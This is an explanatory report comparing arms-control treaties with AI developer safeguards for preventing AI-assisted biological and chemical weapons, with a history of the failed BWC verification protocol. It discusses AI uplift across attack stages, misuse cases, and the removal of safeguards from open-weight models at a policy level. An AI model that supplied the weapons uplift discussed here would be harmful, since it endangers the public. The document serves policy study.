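# Treaties and developer safeguards as ways to prevent AI-enabled biological and chemical weapons

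## What AI could add to biological and chemical weapons, and two ways to respond

Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or other organisms, or the toxins that organisms produce, to cause disease or death in people, animals or crops. Chemical weapons use chemicals that poison the body directly. According to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), a United Nations commission classed both as weapons of mass destruction in 1948, along with atomic and radioactive weapons, and included any future weapon of comparable effect. A nuclear bomb needs scarce material that governments guard closely, and concern about AI assistance has focused mostly on biological weapons and, though they have been studied less in this context, chemical weapons.

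Two treaties outlaw these weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. It had 189 member states in December 2025, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The BWC has no inspectorate, but the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 has a standing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), that collects declarations from member states and inspects their facilities.

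Both treaties are older than the two kinds of AI system that matter here. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Biological design tools are models trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, which scientists use to predict or design such sequences. Either kind could help someone make a weapon. Governments can respond by strengthening agreements between states, or by relying on AI developers to keep their models from helping. China emphasizes agreements between states and Western governments have relied more on developers, though each side does some of both.

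### Dual use

Knowledge that is useful for weapons is usually dual use, meaning that it also serves medicine or industry. Several nations pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now inject tiny doses of it to treat migraine. The CIA once stockpiled saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for suicide and assassination, and neuroscientists depend on it to study how nerves signal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives both examples and describes five cases of worrying biological research by users of the company's Claude models. In one case, a researcher tried to learn which genes let a family of viruses evade the immune system. The answer would be equally useful for weakening a virus and for preserving its strength.

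Software can also be used to help or to harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence on AI risks, describes an early demonstration in which researchers took a tool for making molecules less toxic and reversed it to make them more toxic.

Nathan Paxton writes in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) that the use of a biological tool tells an observer almost nothing about the user's intent. The treaties deal with this by banning agents according to the purpose for which someone holds them. This is harder for an AI developer, which sees requests and has to infer their purpose. Anthropic looked for clues around the requests, such as links to a military institute or efforts to hide a user's location, but still could not say whether the work was legitimate. In the most troubling case, a military institution was planning risky virus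 research. Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at the company, told the New York Times that Anthropic did not know whether anyone meant to use the research to make a weapon (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, 2026).

### States and small groups

A state programme has laboratories, salaried scientists, money and years to spend. It can buy most of what it needs openly by presenting the work as public health or defence. The Soviet organisation Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, and on Anthropic's account, most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Its former deputy director, Ken Alibek, described scientists who learned the real purpose only after they were promoted into an inner circle. Terrorist cells and lone individuals have few of these advantages and must also hide from the local police. They are usually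 called non-state actors, meaning anyone who acts without the lawful authority of a state.

AI would help small groups and states in different ways. Small groups mostly lack expertise, and the fear is that people who could never have tried to make these weapons might now try. States already employ experts, so they stand to gain speed and scale. Specialists disagree about which matters more, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the question as still open.

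Anthropic's five cases are relevant to the second possibility. All involved working scientists, and at least four had ties to state funding or a state institution. The amount of help the scientists got varied widely. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with older, weaker models over several weeks, and Anthropic judged the benefit small and largely clerical. In another case, a newer model, Opus 5, drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity from what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

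These cases are good evidence that state-backed laboratories want these models and find ways to reach them, but weak evidence of weapons work. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the cases before publication, went further than Anthropic and spoke of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". He also told the New York Times that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. China's Foreign Ministry says the country has consistently stood for the complete prohibition of all weapons of mass destruction. The BWC has no inspectorate, so no standing body can check these claims on site.

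### From intent to use

An attack with a biological or chemical weapon takes many steps. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a method for testing models against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, divides biological and chemical attacks into eight steps, from the choice of an agent through acquisition and production to deployment. Other schemes have a different number of steps, but for most purposes it is enough to say that intent comes first and must be followed by knowledge, materials, production and delivery.

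Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet. A large uplift at one stage can still leave the overall chance of success low. Suppose, for illustration, that a small group has a one in ten chance of mastering the knowledge and, if it does, a one in ten chance at each of the three later stages. Its overall chance is one in ten thousand. If AI raised the first chance to one in two and changed nothing else, the overall chance would be five times as high but still only five in ten thousand. A state laboratory that already had the knowledge would gain nothing from that change except perhaps time. The calculation leaves out the possibility that more groups would try if the first step looked easy.

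AI tools have little effect on whether a state wants biological weapons. Paxton notes that these weapons can be cheap and devastating but are slower and less predictable than other arms, so it is not obvious why a state would want them. States that do want them have wider aims, such as security, prestige or the survival of a regime. Paxton sees one indirect way AI could affect intent. If China came to believe that the United States meant to use AI superiority against it, China might also become more suspicious of American biological weapons, and each side would then see the other's precautions as threats.

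AI helps most by providing knowledge. A general-purpose model can gather scattered information, explain it and fit it to the user's situation faster than the user could with a search engine. It can also supply some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people normally pick up in the laboratory or from colleagues. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes testing for this with troubleshooting questions whose answers only someone who had tried the procedure would know. In one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an OpenAI model from 2025 beat 94 per cent of specialists at diagnosing problems in virology protocols. Succeeding in a laboratory takes more than answering written questions well, and the same report calls the evidence that AI helps in practice mixed.

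Design is also part of this stage. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), an assessment by a committee of American scientists, concluded that biological design tools help mainly with forming ideas and designing candidates. The committee thought existing tools could design toxins, which would threaten a local area more than a whole population, but that none could design a virus from scratch. Researchers have since used such a tool to design, from scratch, a virus that infects bacteria.

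AI models cannot supply equipment or controlled substances, and many experts count acquiring these among the barriers that still stop novices. But AI can help with the paperwork of buying. Anthropic found a Russia-based user who had Claude look for intermediaries and draft purchase documents for goods under European trade controls. The goods were unrelated to biological or chemical agents, but any weapons programme has to procure goods, and each request in such a case looks ordinary by itself.

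Production has long been the main obstacle, and the National Academies committee found that AI tools do not necessarily lower it, since a design must still be made before it can do harm. But AI advice can help people doing the laboratory work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, found that leading models were better than experienced laboratory workers at spotting errors in biological protocols, and argued that this could matter most in the building phase, where attempts tend to fail. Automation might matter more in the long run. AI agents can now operate both biological design tools and some laboratory equipment. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, warns that agents and tools together may have abilities that tests of either alone would miss.

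There is much less public evidence about delivery. The nearest real case involves conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, test-fired one, and returned within hours to ask why the test had failed. AI did the work of software engineers, but the group still had to go through physical trial and error. A biological or chemical weapon would bring its own difficulties.

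### Where each instrument acts

The existing defences sit at different points on this chain, and different people run them.

| Stage | Main instruments | Who applies them |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | BWC and CWC prohibitions, diplomacy | States |
| Knowledge | Developer safeguards, codes of conduct for scientists | AI developers, universities, laboratories |
| Materials | Export controls, licences, checks on orders for synthetic DNA | National authorities, suppliers |
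| Production | Laboratory security rules; for chemicals, declarations and inspections | National authorities, OPCW |
| Delivery | Policing and intelligence, disease surveillance, vaccines and treatments | Governments, health services |

Treaties address whole weapons programmes. They make a weapon unlawful whether or not its makers used AI, and where inspectors exist, they make exposure more likely. But treaties bind states and reach private citizens only through national law, which is why Resolution 1540, adopted by the Security Council in 2004, obliges every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. National law has much of its effect when people try to obtain materials, and a check on DNA orders catches a dangerous design just before it is made.

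Developer safeguards, the measures a company takes to keep its models from helping with weapons, act at an earlier stage. The most familiar is training a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers often add a classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. A company's safety framework is its published set of rules for which protections a model must have, given what it can do. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released a model that required extra protections under these rules. OpenAI and Anthropic applied them as a precaution, without firm evidence that their models were dangerous.

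These measures work better against novices than against state laboratories. Anthropic built its biological classifier to keep beginners from acquiring known weapons of catastrophic potential, and by design it let through most of the toxin research in the company's last two cases. All such controls also depend on the developer still running the model. Most biological design tools are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. A user who has downloaded such a model can remove many of its safeguards.

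### Two emphases

China's government puts agreements between states first. When a Bloomberg reporter asked in September 2026 how China assessed the risk that AI might help to make biological weapons, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for a global framework with the United Nations as the main channel. He said that individual countries or companies could hardly produce an effective solution alone, according to the Beijing Daily's *中方如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险* (2026). Two weeks earlier, China had opened an international workshop in Hangzhou on AI and chemical safety, where a vice minister promised to build AI tools in support of the CWC, as Xinhua's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026) reported. But Guo also cited domestic measures, including a new edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework issued the day before. The Shanghai laboratory's tests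 also closely resemble those that American companies run.

Western governments have relied more on the companies that build the most capable models, and those companies have largely written their own rules. Some now ask for legal duties. The Congressional Research Service notes that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed requiring leading developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, reduce those risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. But Western states also belong to both conventions, and they take part with China in the talks on strengthening the BWC. When those talks resumed in August 2026, states still disagreed over how freely biological materials and technology should cross borders. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the working group had five negotiating days left to finish its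 report to the 2027 review conference.

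## What the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions prohibit, and whom they bind

The BWC, a short treaty of fifteen articles, opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of biological weapons, so states could still make and store them. The CWC adopted the BWC's central idea two decades later and added a system for checking that states comply.

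### The working articles of the BWC

Under Article I, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Under this rule, known as the general purpose criterion, whether an agent is lawful depends on why someone holds it, and the treaty contains no list of agents. A laboratory may keep a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine, but if it grows far more than that work could need, the surplus breaks the treaty. Article I also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. It does not mention use, but a later review conference treated use as a violation too, reasoning that nobody can use a weapon without first possessing it.

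The criterion covers viruses that an AI model might design, without any amendment to the treaty, even though nobody negotiating in 1971 was thinking of them. But applying it requires someone to judge purpose, and the BWC does not assign that task to anyone in particular.

Article III, as reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, bars states from transferring agents or weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", which would include a terrorist cell. Its ban on assisting, encouraging or inducing others to make them is narrower and mentions only states, groups of states and international organizations.

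Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention applies to private people indirectly, by requiring each state to take whatever measures are necessary to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. The treaty does not specify the measures, so one government can pass a long biosecurity law while another adds a single provision to its criminal code.

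A state that suspects another of violating the Biological Weapons Convention can consult other members under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. Russia did both in 2022, which was only the second use of Article V and the first of Article VI. *BWC Article X* (2025), a study based on interviews with delegations, recounts that Russia accused public health laboratories in Ukraine of violating the treaty with American support. Ukraine and the United States replied that the work was legitimate and that they had documented it publicly for years. The Security Council rejected Russia's draft resolution. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, so the complaint procedure is weakest against those five states and their allies.

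Article X gives states a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful uses of biology. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela often argue that sanctions and export controls, especially American ones, break this promise. The accused governments reply that they do not restrict legitimate transfers. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the same dispute was part of the failed protocol negotiations of the 1990s and underlies the current disagreement over transfers, in which exporting countries want to keep sovereign control and importing countries want a way to counter refusals. Since Article X covers information as well as equipment, a government that could not get access to a powerful biological AI model might make the same complaint.

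### What the CWC adds

The CWC applies the general purpose criterion to toxic chemicals, which it defines as any that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through their action on living processes. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, research or policing, and keeps an amount consistent with that purpose. Police may therefore use tear gas on rioters, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) notes that the organisation's technical visits to Ukraine confirmed a riot control agent in several battlefield samples.

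The same statement covers epibatidine, a toxin from a South American frog that chemists can also make in the laboratory. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with it. Epibatidine is on none of the CWC's lists, but the Director-General replied that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon, whatever its origin, and that the BWC could also apply. A new toxin designed with an AI tool would fall under both treaties in the same way. Bacteria and viruses, including those that can spread from person to person, fall only under the BWC, which has no inspectors.

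The CWC's three lists, or schedules, determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no use outside weapons, Schedule 2 those with some commercial use, and Schedule 3 those that industry makes in large quantities. States must also declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. OPCW inspectors visit a selection of the declared sites. In 2025 they carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries, 130 of them at plants making unlisted chemicals.

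China had received 701 OPCW inspections by the end of 2024, more than any other member, and 508 of them were at civilian industrial sites, according to China's State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). Many of the others presumably concerned the chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China during the Second World War, which the OPCW also inspects. China's *Statement By the Head of the Chinese Delegation During the General Debate* (2025) puts recent industry inspections at 33 a year, about a sixth of the world total, and reports that none left an issue needing further attention. These figures are good evidence that China accepts routine inspection of its chemical industry, the largest in the world, but they are not evidence about its biological laboratories.

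The CWC provides challenge inspections for suspicious sites that a state has not declared. Any member can request one at short notice, anywhere on another member's territory, and the other state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a request only by a three-quarters majority. No state has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, probably because a failed accusation would be embarrassing and might provoke an accusation in return.

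Syria is the hardest test of the system so far. It joined the CWC in 2013, but only 7 of the 26 problems the OPCW has found in its declarations since 2014 are resolved. More than 100 locations may have been part of its weapons programme. Investigators also found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter dropped a pressurised cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people and affecting dozens more. Syria's new government is more cooperative, but when inspectors went to a base in January 2026 to examine 75 suspect cylinders, they learned that someone had removed them a month earlier, reportedly for destruction at a scrapyard.

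So membership and inspections did not stop a determined government from keeping and using chemical weapons, but they did produce a public finding about who was responsible. The BWC has no standing body to produce such a finding. China supports stronger treaties but objects to the OPCW assigning responsibility for attacks. Shen (2026), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, argued that the team that identifies perpetrators goes beyond what the CWC allows.

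### Two unequal institutions

The BWC's only permanent staff work in a small Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, which organises meetings and helps states with paperwork. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five of the unit's officers and an intern. At that meeting, 119 delegations could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure.

| | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|
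| Member states | 189 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | Five officers named in December 2025 | About 500 |
| Yearly budget | Low millions of dollars | €82.9 million in 2026 |
| Routine inspections in 2025 | None | 200 at industrial sites |
| Response to suspicion | Consultation, or complaint to the Security Council | Consultation, challenge inspection, investigation of alleged use |

The OPCW's advantage is large, but its resources are tight. Its 2026 budget allocates €33.2 million to verification, and 32 members were behind on their payments when it was adopted, according to OPCW (2025). India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) puts the normal pre-pandemic number of industry inspections at 241 a year. The plan for 2026 is 210, and the Director-General warned in March that travel costs and worsening security might prevent even that many. The OPCW's power to open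 investigations is also limited. The Director-General said it had no authority to act on its own initiative on allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war, and had not received a sufficiently substantiated request.

### Three cases

If a government uses AI models to design an agent or plan its production, Article I of each treaty forbids the programme just as it would without AI. The treaties bind any government that has joined them. Israel and Egypt are not full members of either treaty, Syria has signed but not ratified the BWC, and North Korea belongs to the BWC but not the CWC.

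For member states, the conventions' weakness is in detecting violations. Design work on a computer produces no material to count, and a state can describe much of it as defence, because the conventions allow work for protective purposes. Declarations, inspections or missing precursor chemicals may eventually reveal chemical weapons production. For biological weapons, other states must rely on their own intelligence and then on Articles V and VI of the Biological Weapons Convention.

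Neither treaty binds individuals directly, so a private person who asks a chatbot how to make a poison gas does not violate either one, but may well be breaking national law. Article VII of the CWC requires states to prohibit people and companies from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do, to back the prohibition with criminal penalties, and to apply it to their citizens abroad. Article IV of the BWC is less demanding and leaves the details open. Resolution 1540 applies alongside both treaties.

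How well this works depends on the country. Some have weak laws or few police who could recognise the crime. Whether the conversation with the chatbot is an offence depends on how national law treats attempts and preparation. Routine inspections go to declared facilities, and most of the plants they cover make chemicals by the tonne, so they would miss a person working in a rented room.

The treaties are least useful when a company releases a model that could help someone make weapons. Under the CWC, states may not "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty bans, and Article VII requires them to apply the same rule to companies. But a company that offers a general-purpose model to millions of customers is not obviously assisting any one of them, and a criminal court would probably ask what the company knew. Under the BWC, the best argument for covering developers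 rests on the word "prevent" in Article IV, which a government could take to mean that developers must test their models and restrict dangerous uses.

Neither treaty requires a government to take that view. Neither requires anyone to test a model before release or sets a capability level at which protections become compulsory. A state could comply with every inspection and declaration while its companies released any model they chose.

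### Whether a model or its output can be a banned item

Neither treaty mentions software in its bans or defines what it means to "develop" a weapon. The bans can therefore be read narrowly or broadly, and states have not settled which reading is right.

On the narrow reading, the bans cover physical things. The BWC lists agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery, and the CWC's clause on equipment covers only equipment specifically designed for use with chemical munitions and devices. Neither a language model nor the text it produces fits any of these descriptions. The BWC's wording gives this reading some support, because its drafters included "scientific and technological information" among the things states promise to share in Article X but left it out of the ban on transfers in Article III.

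On the broad reading, a design that a government orders for a weapons programme is already part of developing the weapon, because development begins well before anyone has made a sample. The ban on assisting "in any way" also seems wide enough to include advice. Otherwise, a state could lawfully send another state complete instructions as long as it sent no equipment, which would be strange.

The broad reading is stronger when a model would serve a weapons programme. If a government trained a model to design agents for its army, the general purpose criterion would count against the model. The criterion would count in favour of a general-purpose model, since nearly all its uses are peaceful. The hard cases fall between these, such as a biological design tool that a company exports to a laboratory with military links. Governments also disagree about who should decide such cases. *BWC Article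 X* notes that some treat Article III as a national matter and others as a responsibility that all members share. The exporting government would decide alone whether to allow a model's sale if this is a national matter, but other states could ask for a say if the responsibility is shared.

### What the OPCW has done about AI

The OPCW has done more on AI than any body under the BWC, though most of its work so far has been study and training. Its scientific advisers mentioned the growth of chemical databases as early as 2012. In October 2024 it and Morocco held a conference on AI in Rabat, and in January 2025 it set up a one-year working group of 15 experts on AI. It is funding four research projects on using AI to identify chemicals and trace their origin.

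The group's report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), makes 16 recommendations. The group found that AI tools for planning chemical synthesis can reduce the time and expertise needed to make toxic chemicals, a task that has always depended on practical experience. Some vendors offer these tools with little or no check on who is using them. The experts were also concerned about cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and robots do the experiments. These customers might never buy a precursor or touch any equipment, so authorities that monitor purchases would see only part of the activity. The report cites a RAND study that identified 15 organisations running such laboratories.

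To address misuse, the report recommends that the OPCW keep a list of companies that sell synthesis tools, tell them about the CWC and encourage them to adopt safeguards. The OPCW would also draw up warning signs for national authorities to look for, such as unusual patterns of queries. Possible safeguards include identity checks, filters and tests for dangerous capability before release, which resemble what large AI developers already do. All of this would be voluntary for the companies. The experts say the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but they think it could contribute to certification standards.

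Other recommendations would help the OPCW do its existing job better. The experts want an AI system to help staff process declarations, with people checking the results. They also suggest using models to search for dangerous chemicals missing from the schedules. Thousands of unlisted chemicals related to known chemical weapons may be similarly lethal. The general purpose criterion already bans them as weapons, so the benefit of finding them would be knowing what to look for.

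Governments' first reactions were cautiously positive. The European Union (2026) welcomed the report and offered to keep funding such work. India (2026) asked for consultations on the recommendations and their cost, and insisted that people keep control of verification. China had said in November 2025 that it supported the OPCW's "in-depth participation" in AI governance. That sounds more ambitious than the experts' view of the mandate, but China did not propose giving the organisation power over AI companies.

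China has contributed mainly by hosting meetings. Its first workshop with the OPCW brought 39 participants from 28 countries to Shanghai from 17 to 20 June 2025. According to the OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025), they heard 13 presentations, visited a chemical industry park and studied China's AI rules as an example of regulation. They discussed the risk that terrorists might use drug-discovery tools to create toxic chemicals, and recommended that the OPCW consider using AI in its own work. The OPCW's expert group met there the following week. According to eHangzhou's *China to promote intl cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026), the second workshop, in Hangzhou in September 2026, drew nearly 50 participants from 31 countries and added tabletop exercises. The workshops are useful training, particularly for officials from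 developing countries, but they created no new obligations for states or companies.

The BWC has no scientific advisory body that could produce a comparable report. IAP, a global network of science academies, held a trial meeting of such a body in Trieste in February 2024, where 38 experts from 32 countries discussed AI and called for continuous review of its effects on biology. In August 2026 BWC members were still negotiating over a permanent body. Some wanted it to report every year, and others wanted only the five-yearly review conferences to consider its reports. The chair of the talks suggested finding ways for the 2027 conference to put decisions into effect immediately, since some decisions might otherwise have to wait for the next conference, in 2032.

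## The failed negotiation of a verification protocol, 1991–2001

In 2001 the members of the BWC were considering a draft protocol that would have added mandatory declarations, laboratory visits, investigations and a standing organisation to carry them out. The United States rejected the draft that July, and the talks collapsed within a month. Some of the people involved thought the United States had thrown away a nearly finished agreement, while others thought the talks would have failed anyway.

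### VEREX and the 1994 mandate

At review conferences in 1986 and 1991, members agreed to voluntary yearly exchanges of information about biodefence programmes and high-containment laboratories, but the returns were patchy. In 1991 some governments also wanted to negotiate a binding agreement. According to Kenneth Ward's *The BWC Protocol* (2004), the United States blocked this because it believed that no international body could verify the ban, and it agreed only to a technical study by experts. Ward was deputy head of the American delegation to the talks that followed, until February 2001.

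The study, known as VEREX, assessed 21 possible measures (listed in UNODA 2023). Some needed no access to a site, such as monitoring scientific publications, exchanging data on transfers and production, or watching facilities by satellite. Others would have sent people into sites to interview staff, audit records, take samples or install monitoring instruments. Ward dismisses the results as vague and inconclusive. Barbara Rosenberg, who chaired a working group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists, read them more favourably. She wrote in *Allergic Reaction* that VEREX had concluded that available measures would strengthen the treaty. The two readings are compatible, because a measure can make cheating harder without being able to show that nobody cheats.

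American policy changed under President Clinton. Officials still doubted that anyone could verify the BWC, but they thought more openness about biological work would deter some violations. In September 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding agreement and gave it four subjects. Western states wanted two closely related ones, measures to promote compliance and better exchanges of information. Russia insisted on definitions of the treaty's terms. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of developing countries alongside which China negotiated, insisted on measures to carry out Article X, the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes. The group worked by consensus, so each bloc could hold up the parts it disliked until it got the parts it wanted.

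### The rolling text

About 55 of the BWC's 143 members took an active part in the talks, which began in 1995. From July 1997 they worked on a "rolling text", a draft that they revised from session to session, putting square brackets around disputed words. One sentence about voluntary visits had three alternative verbs, "request", "volunteer for" and "invite", and the words "the Organisation" were also in brackets. By spring 2001 the draft was 343 pages long and contained about 1,400 brackets.

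Many of the brackets reflected disagreement about what the protocol was for. Russia wanted it to define more than a dozen terms, including "biological agent" and "hostile purposes", and to set quantities of each agent below which a facility would count as compliant. Both ideas would have weakened the general purpose criterion. Under the thresholds, for example, a state could have kept a small amount of an agent for a weapons programme without breaking the rules. A Canadian delegate asked sarcastically whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it did not know what the words meant. Ward suspected that Russia was protecting an illegal programme. This is an inference from Russia's negotiating positions, but those positions would have protected such a programme.

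Developing countries were more concerned about trade. Brugger reports in *BWC Ad Hoc Group Meets With 'Mixed' Results* that China, India, Iran, Pakistan and five others wanted a panel with the power to overturn a government's refusal to export biotechnology. Their main target was the Australia Group, a set of mostly Western states that coordinate export controls on goods useful for chemical and biological weapons. Western governments said this would override their sovereignty. Ward adds the practical objection that a government defending a refusal would have had to show the panel its secret intelligence about the buyer.

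The Western states were also divided among themselves. The European Union wanted something close to the CWC, with broad declarations and random inspections. One faction in Washington agreed, but another thought biology was too different from chemistry and wanted a much smaller protocol. Neither faction won, and the United States gave little leadership for most of the talks. According to a later account quoted by Dando and Whitby (2025), a protocol "was never a priority objective" for senior American political leaders.

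### How the composite text would have worked

The group's chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, consulted delegations in private for months and issued a complete draft of his own on 30 March 2001. According to the Arms Control Association, it had 210 pages, 30 articles, three annexes and nine appendices. Tóth kept the wording that states had already agreed and chose a compromise where they still disagreed. *Chair's "Composite Text" Receives Mixed Reaction* (Rissanen, 2001) reported that he told delegates on the opening day of the April session that he had meant to make all of them unhappy.

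The journal that published Rosenberg's *US Policy and the BWC Protocol* also printed an article-by-article summary of this composite text. Each state would first have declared any offensive programme it had run between 1946 and the date it joined the BWC, and any defensive work in the ten years before the protocol took effect. It would then have made a yearly declaration covering biodefence programmes, maximum-containment laboratories, certain work with listed agents, vaccine plants, and some other production sites. The yearly declaration would have included high-containment laboratories only if they were larger than 100 square metres and had either made vaccines or similar products or genetically modified a listed agent. A state more than six months late with its yearly declaration would have lost access to everyone else's.

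The rules for biodefence were looser. Every state had to summarise its programme, but it had to describe in full only those facilities that did certain kinds of research and had more than about 15 staff. It only had to list smaller facilities, and nobody would visit them.

Inspectors from a new organisation would have made up to 120 visits a year worldwide, of three kinds:

- Between 60 and 90 would have been transparency visits to declared facilities chosen at random. No state would have received more than seven a year, and every state that declared a facility would have received at least two in five years.
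- Between 6 and 30 would have been assistance visits, which a state could request for help with matters such as laboratory safety.
- Clarification visits would have dealt with a specific doubt about a declaration, and would have come out of the same total.

A clarification visit was the last step of a slow procedure described in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen, 2001). The state being questioned had 30 days to answer in writing. If its answer did not settle the matter, the two sides would meet, and the head of the organisation could then suggest that the state invite a visit. If the state did not invite one within 21 days, the matter went to the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, which could order a visit by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote. If the doubt concerned an undeclared facility, the state could choose ordinary diplomatic consultations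 instead.

A suspected violation could have led to a field investigation at the scene of an alleged attack or suspicious outbreak of disease, or to a facility investigation at a particular site. Tóth used both of the procedures that states wanted for starting investigations. Western states mostly favoured a "red light" procedure, in which an investigation would start automatically unless the Council voted to stop it. Many developing countries favoured a "green light" procedure, in which an investigation would start only if the Council voted for it.

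| Subject of the request | Vote in the Executive Council |
|---|---|
| Alleged attack on the requesting state's own territory | Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote against |
| Alleged attack on another state's territory | Goes ahead unless a majority votes against |
| Suspicious outbreak on the requesting state's own territory | Goes ahead unless two-thirds vote against |
| Suspicious outbreak on another state's territory | Needs a majority in favour |
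| Suspect facility | Needs a majority in favour |

Investigations would have been hardest to start where a state was most likely to be hiding something. A request to examine another country's laboratory needed a majority in favour, unlike a challenge inspection under the CWC. Even so, the procedure would have given states a new way to press for an investigation. In 1979 anthrax broke out near a secret Soviet weapons facility in Sverdlovsk, and Moscow blamed tainted meat until President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Rosenberg thought that, had the procedure existed, other states would have been willing to demand an investigation and the Soviet Union would have had to refuse in public.

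The draft protocol protected secrets mainly by letting the host decide what visitors saw. Hosts received two weeks' notice of transparency visits. Visitors could not take samples, and their report could not mention that the host had refused a request. States did not have to include confidential business information in their declarations. Most drug factories were exempt from visits, at least until the protocol's first review conference. During an investigation, the host had to make every reasonable effort to show that it was complying, but it still made the final decision on access.

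Tóth's compromise on exports, which he called half a loaf, would have required states to pass laws regulating transfers and to report yearly totals for a few kinds of equipment. States could have consulted each other about refusals, but no panel could have overturned one, and the Australia Group would have continued to exist.

### China's objections

China was among the text's sharpest critics. When talks resumed on 23 April, its ambassador, Hu Xiaodi, called the draft one-sided and far from a final agreement. China said the text had not properly dealt with clarification visits, decisions on investigations, the "triggers" that determine what a state must declare, or transfers. Brugger's *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed* reports that China, Cuba and Pakistan wanted to keep negotiating from the rolling text and use Tóth's version as reference material.

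Many developing countries complained about clarification visits because they expected to receive more than their share. China and Iran wanted to settle doubts about undeclared facilities through ordinary consultations, with no compulsory visits, but the EU considered compulsory visits essential. Developing countries generally favoured the green-light procedure for investigations because they feared that others would abuse the right to request one. They also wanted the burden of declarations to fall on rich countries, which had most of the relevant facilities. China wanted states to declare past programmes back to 1925, which would have included Japan's wartime activities, whereas Tóth's starting date of 1946 excluded them.

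China cared most about transfers. In a paper of 8 May it proposed a common list of controlled goods, certificates from buyers, free trade among members, and a procedure for disputes over refusals. It also called for abolishing "discriminatory" export arrangements, by which it meant the Australia Group. Hu said China did not object to national export laws as such, only to controls outside the protocol that conflicted with it. Article X gave China's side a legal argument, but the Italian ambassador identified the proposal's weakest point by asking whether the countries making such proposals would really let an international body overrule them when they had refused a sale on national security grounds.

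The UN's *Joint statement on the process of the BTWC Ad Hoc Group Negotiations* (2001) records a joint paper of 4 May from China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. The seven warned that fewer than 30 working days remained and called for an immediate return to the rolling text. As Rissanen observed, they did not explain how returning to a draft full of brackets would get the group to an agreement faster. Three days later, India and Mexico joined the seven in a second paper demanding multilateral control of exports.

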